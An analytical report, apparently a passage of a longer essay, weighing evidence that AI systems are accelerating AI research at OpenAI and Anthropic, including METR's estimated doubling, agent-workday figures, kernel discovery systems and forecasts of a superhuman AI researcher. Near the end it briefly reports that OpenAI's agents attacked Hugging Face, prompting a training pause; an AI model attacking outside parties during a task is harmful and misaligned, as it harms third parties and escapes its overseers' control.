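Researchers estimate *r* by dividing the growth of efficiency by the growth of cumulative effort, both on a logarithmic scale. Their estimates therefore depend on the disputed speed of algorithmic progress. If cumulative effort triples every year (an invented figure), *r* is 1 when algorithms improve 3× a year, 2.1 at 10×, and 0.4 at the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small models.

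Anson Ho of Epoch AI notes that published estimates of *r* fall on both sides of 1. Many may be too low because they assume progress of 3× a year, which Ho now considers too slow. But they also attribute to research effort gains that may have come from larger training runs, since the benefit of the transformer grew with scale. Correcting for this would lower *r*. Ho now thinks a self-sustaining acceleration is less likely than before, but still possible.

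### One gain, a gain every week, and free engineers

To see how little one 1% gain feeds back, assume generously that it raises all research effort by 1%. If cumulative effort would have tripled over the next year, it now grows by a factor of 3.02. With *r* = 1, the developer ends the year another 2.2 days ahead, on top of the original 3.3. Even this overstates the effect, because a faster kernel lets researchers run more experiments but doesn't help them think of any. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computing for experiments count equally:

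pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × experiment computing)

In this model, 1% more computing makes progress only 0.5% faster, and the feedback falls to about one day.

A 1% cut in training time every week would make training 1.69 times as fast after a year. Added to algorithmic progress of 3× a year, that would make the pace 48% faster, or 23% faster if algorithms already improve 10× a year. The gains would pass the rate test for as long as they continued. If they all came from better kernels, though, a run that started at 40% utilisation would reach the practical peak of an H100 after about 69 weeks and the theoretical peak after 91. New chips would make room for further gains, but some of those gains would only recover utilisation lost in the switch.

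Freeing engineers could matter more than the faster kernel. Suppose it takes 12 weeks to test a new model design, and for three of those weeks everyone waits for an expert to write a kernel. If a discovery system writes it in one week, the test takes 10 weeks, and the laboratory can test 20% more designs one after another in the same period. If the researchers have other work to do while they wait, the laboratory saves only two weeks of one engineer's time. Google and Meta have not published how often their researchers wait for a kernel.

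### OpenAI's figures on agent work

The best public data on how much research AI systems do come from two OpenAI reports. *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) counts eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday. By mid-August, the company's research staff used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of their own. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, describes this as more than three days of research output per human day, but OpenAI measured the agents' running time, not their output.

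The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August. OpenAI links this to growing use of its coding agent but notes that its computing supply grew a lot too. Clearer evidence comes from the office hours that several teams held to help colleagues whose experiments had failed. Attendance fell so far in 2026 that one team stopped holding them, apparently because agents now solve many of these problems.

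Agents still needed help with longer tasks. In the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what agents wrote was high-level planning.

In November, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) updated the figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided in October, up from 23% in March, and the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, up from just over $600 in August. Success varied greatly with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports a 79% success rate for monitoring training runs, while agents failed at 75% of complex tasks in the code that runs finished models. Discovery systems have had their clearest successes in closely related code, on tasks that a person had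 already set up so that a computer could score the results.

A rough estimate of what 3.1 agent-workdays might add assumes that an agent's hour is as productive as a researcher's, and that quadrupling the number of workers only doubles output, because they duplicate effort and wait for one another. One human day plus 3.1 agent days then equals about two days of useful labour. In Cotra's model, doubling labour without extra computing makes algorithms improve √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. If algorithms had been improving 10× a year and training compute keeps growing 5× a year, overall progress is about 25% faster. Each assumption could easily be wrong, but the result is much larger than the effect of a 1% gain and well below Anthropic's threshold.

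### A doubling of pace at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the largest estimate for a whole laboratory. It concludes that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true factor were closer to 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI.

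The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more when it began in late 2025.

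If METR is right, Anthropic is at or near its own threshold for accelerated AI research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) traces how the company's position developed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version of the same report, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and conceded that the true figure might be higher, though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR called it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic then acknowledged in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR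 but not on this assessment, thinks it already has.

Cotra also explains why doubling the pace requires a far larger increase in research labour. If training compute still grows 5× a year, all of the acceleration has to come from algorithms. They would have to improve 500× a year instead of 10×, which is 2.7 times as fast on a logarithmic scale. Labour is only half of the input in Cotra's model, so it would have to rise by 2.7², or about sevenfold. Easy discoveries also run out sooner at a faster pace, so Cotra raises the estimate to about tenfold, equivalent to researchers doing ten days' work every day.

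Anthropic's staff informally report an even larger uplift of about 12×, but such self-reports have a poor record. When the company cited a 4× figure in April, Redwood Research, in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, considered it very unlikely that AI was as useful as having every employee do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. METR (2026) found that a staff survey behind an earlier Anthropic risk report gave little evidence about the level of risk, partly because the survey was small, its questions were coarse, and people answer such questions inaccurately. Output figures have a similar problem. Tom's Hardware reports that a typical Anthropic engineer merges eight times as much code per quarter as in 2021–2025, but Anthropic itself says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

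### Doubts about the doubling

Outsiders cannot check most of the case because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR says that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can inspect the argument from benchmark scores, but METR's reasons for crediting AI with about 80% of the acceleration were redacted.

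The benchmark scores are open to dispute. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell from 1.9 to 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do. Epoch AI finds that the best publicly available models have improved by a steady 14 points a year on its own index since September 2024. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, responds that public models are the wrong ones to measure because companies keep stronger models for internal use. Adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

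In Epoch AI's figures, models without reasoning improved by only 6 points a year, while reasoning models improved more than twice as fast. Reasoning is a single new way of training and using models, so the pace can evidently double without any automation of research. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* also suggests two ordinary causes for the jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The model may have used unusually large amounts of training compute, in which case the faster pace might not last, and Anthropic may optimise its models for its internal benchmarks. METR had access to the compute data, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR's researchers are confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. This answers the first suggestion fairly well but leaves the second open, since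 much of METR's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

### Forecasts built on the estimate

METR's report changed some forecasts considerably. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Taking 80% of METR's extra 0.9 gives the same result, since that adds about 0.7 to the original speed of 1. The group, which belongs to the AI Futures Project, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. A company with such a system would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the system, even if the humans were the best in the world.

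| Method | Expected arrival |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, assuming a 1.7× speedup in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Recent growth in AI's skill at choosing experiments, in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Growth in the share of Anthropic's research that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Growth in the uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |

The methods are less independent than the table suggests, because all of them rely on data from Anthropic and two also rely on METR's estimate of the recent pace. The forecast also changed very quickly. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that the group's dates had hardly changed. Even with the settings of Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, the group's model gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7× speedup by November. Either the model was badly wrong or METR's estimate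 is too high, and the forecasters chose to trust the estimate. When they also assumed that the speedup had been 1.2× in May, the model's expected dates were later than without that assumption.

A lasting speedup of 1.7× easily passes the lead test if competitors have no similar speedup. The developer gains 0.7 months on them every month, so it is three months ahead after a little over four. Based on OpenAI's data, at least one competitor appears to be speeding up too, which would shrink the lead without slowing the field as a whole.

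### Computing, large tests and parallel work

The main argument against a lasting acceleration is that research needs more than labour. OpenAI expects that the tasks hardest to automate will become the bottleneck as agents take over the rest, and that the supply of computing power will matter more over time.

Events at OpenAI in August suggest that computing power is already scarce. The company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in one week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59%. About 85% of the freed capacity went to other models. Researchers who can find a use for that many chips within a week would presumably also use the computing time that a faster kernel saves.

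Supporters of discovery systems have a good reply to this, because faster kernels relieve this shortage. Amazon's agent made most of Nvidia's training recipes run 7% to 26% faster. In Cotra's model, speeding up experiments by that much makes algorithmic progress 3% to 12% faster. Raising utilisation from 40% to the theoretical peak would make algorithmic progress 58% faster. But these effects would fade, because each further discovery takes more work. A one-off increase in computing therefore leaves a developer further along but eventually progressing at the old rate.

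Large-scale testing is harder to speed up. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other ideas look bad at small scale but work at large scale. Training on human feedback and training models to reason would probably have seemed useless on a model as small as GPT-2. If researchers can only learn which ideas work by running large tests, a thousand extra AI researchers will mostly add to the queue of ideas waiting to be tested.

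Ho considers several ways around this. Automated researchers might find many methods that bring large gains at every size, or methods that look unimpressive in small runs but pay off in large ones. They might also improve the training data, which could depend less on scale than new model designs do. Ho suspects that such discoveries are hard, since people would otherwise have made more of them, but cannot rule out that very capable AI systems would make them.

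Developers can usually test a new kernel without a series of larger and larger training runs, because a discovery system can time it on the same chip and matrix shapes that the full run will use. But the speedup from better kernels is limited, because chip utilisation cannot exceed 100%. New training methods don't have that limit, but developers do need the series of larger runs to find out whether they work.

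The work that people still have to do also limits the speedup, by Amdahl's law. A tenfold labour uplift is possible only if the work that AI cannot speed up took no more than a tenth of researchers' time. This seems unlikely, given that OpenAI's agents fail to finish more than half of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. However, Anthropic's internal models may be better, and success rates on requested tasks do not capture the experiments that agents run and nobody would otherwise have had time for. Labour may also contribute more to progress than Cotra assumes. If its exponent in the model were 0.7 instead of 0.5, making algorithmic progress 2.7 times as fast would take about four times the labour instead of seven.

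METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica. This is the most direct answer to the sceptics, because METR saw data from inside a lab. But Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell whether METR examined large-scale testing closely enough.

Safety checks may also limit the pace of AI research. Kahn reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects progress to depend increasingly on how confident developers are in their monitoring of models. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026, after its agents attacked the company Hugging Face. The pause was about four times as long as the 3.3 days of progress gained from a 1% cut in training time.

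### Discovery systems or general agents

No company has published how much of its research speedup comes from discovery systems and how much from general agents. OpenAI and Anthropic have released the most data on the pace of their research, while most published results from discovery systems come from Google, Meta and Amazon. OpenAI sorts its agents' output by the kind of work, such as writing code, monitoring runs or planning, but not by whether a person set the evaluator in advance.

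The size of known kernel gains suggests that discovery systems directly contributed only a small part of the acceleration. If they had made all of Anthropic's training 20% faster within a year, which is towards the upper end of Amazon's gains on Nvidia's recipes, that would supply about 5% to 7% of the extra progress needed to double the pace, measured on a logarithmic scale. This speedup might not count towards the acceleration that METR attributes to AI. A faster kernel lets the same chips perform more operations, so its effect may appear in the data as growth in training compute, which METR has largely ruled out as an explanation.

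The indirect contribution is harder to bound. Faster kernels allow more experiments, and some of those experiments lead to better algorithms. Under Cotra's model, if kernel improvements made experiments 20% faster, algorithmic progress would be about 10% faster. It would need to be 170% faster to double the overall pace. But if a new chip or model design was unusable until somebody wrote a kernel for it, the kernel could contribute much more to progress than its speedup suggests.

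The two categories also overlap. Amazon's record on Nvidia's kernel benchmark came from more than a thousand agents running Claude, a general model, inside a search with a fixed evaluator. A researcher can also ask a coding agent to write an evaluator and then test hundreds of variants against it. OpenAI would probably count that as agent use, although the agent has built a small discovery system. Better general models also improve discovery systems. Even with complete records of agent use, the division between the two categories would therefore still depend partly on how they are defined. Records of how much computing each new kernel saved, and which experiments used the saved time, would clarify more of that division.
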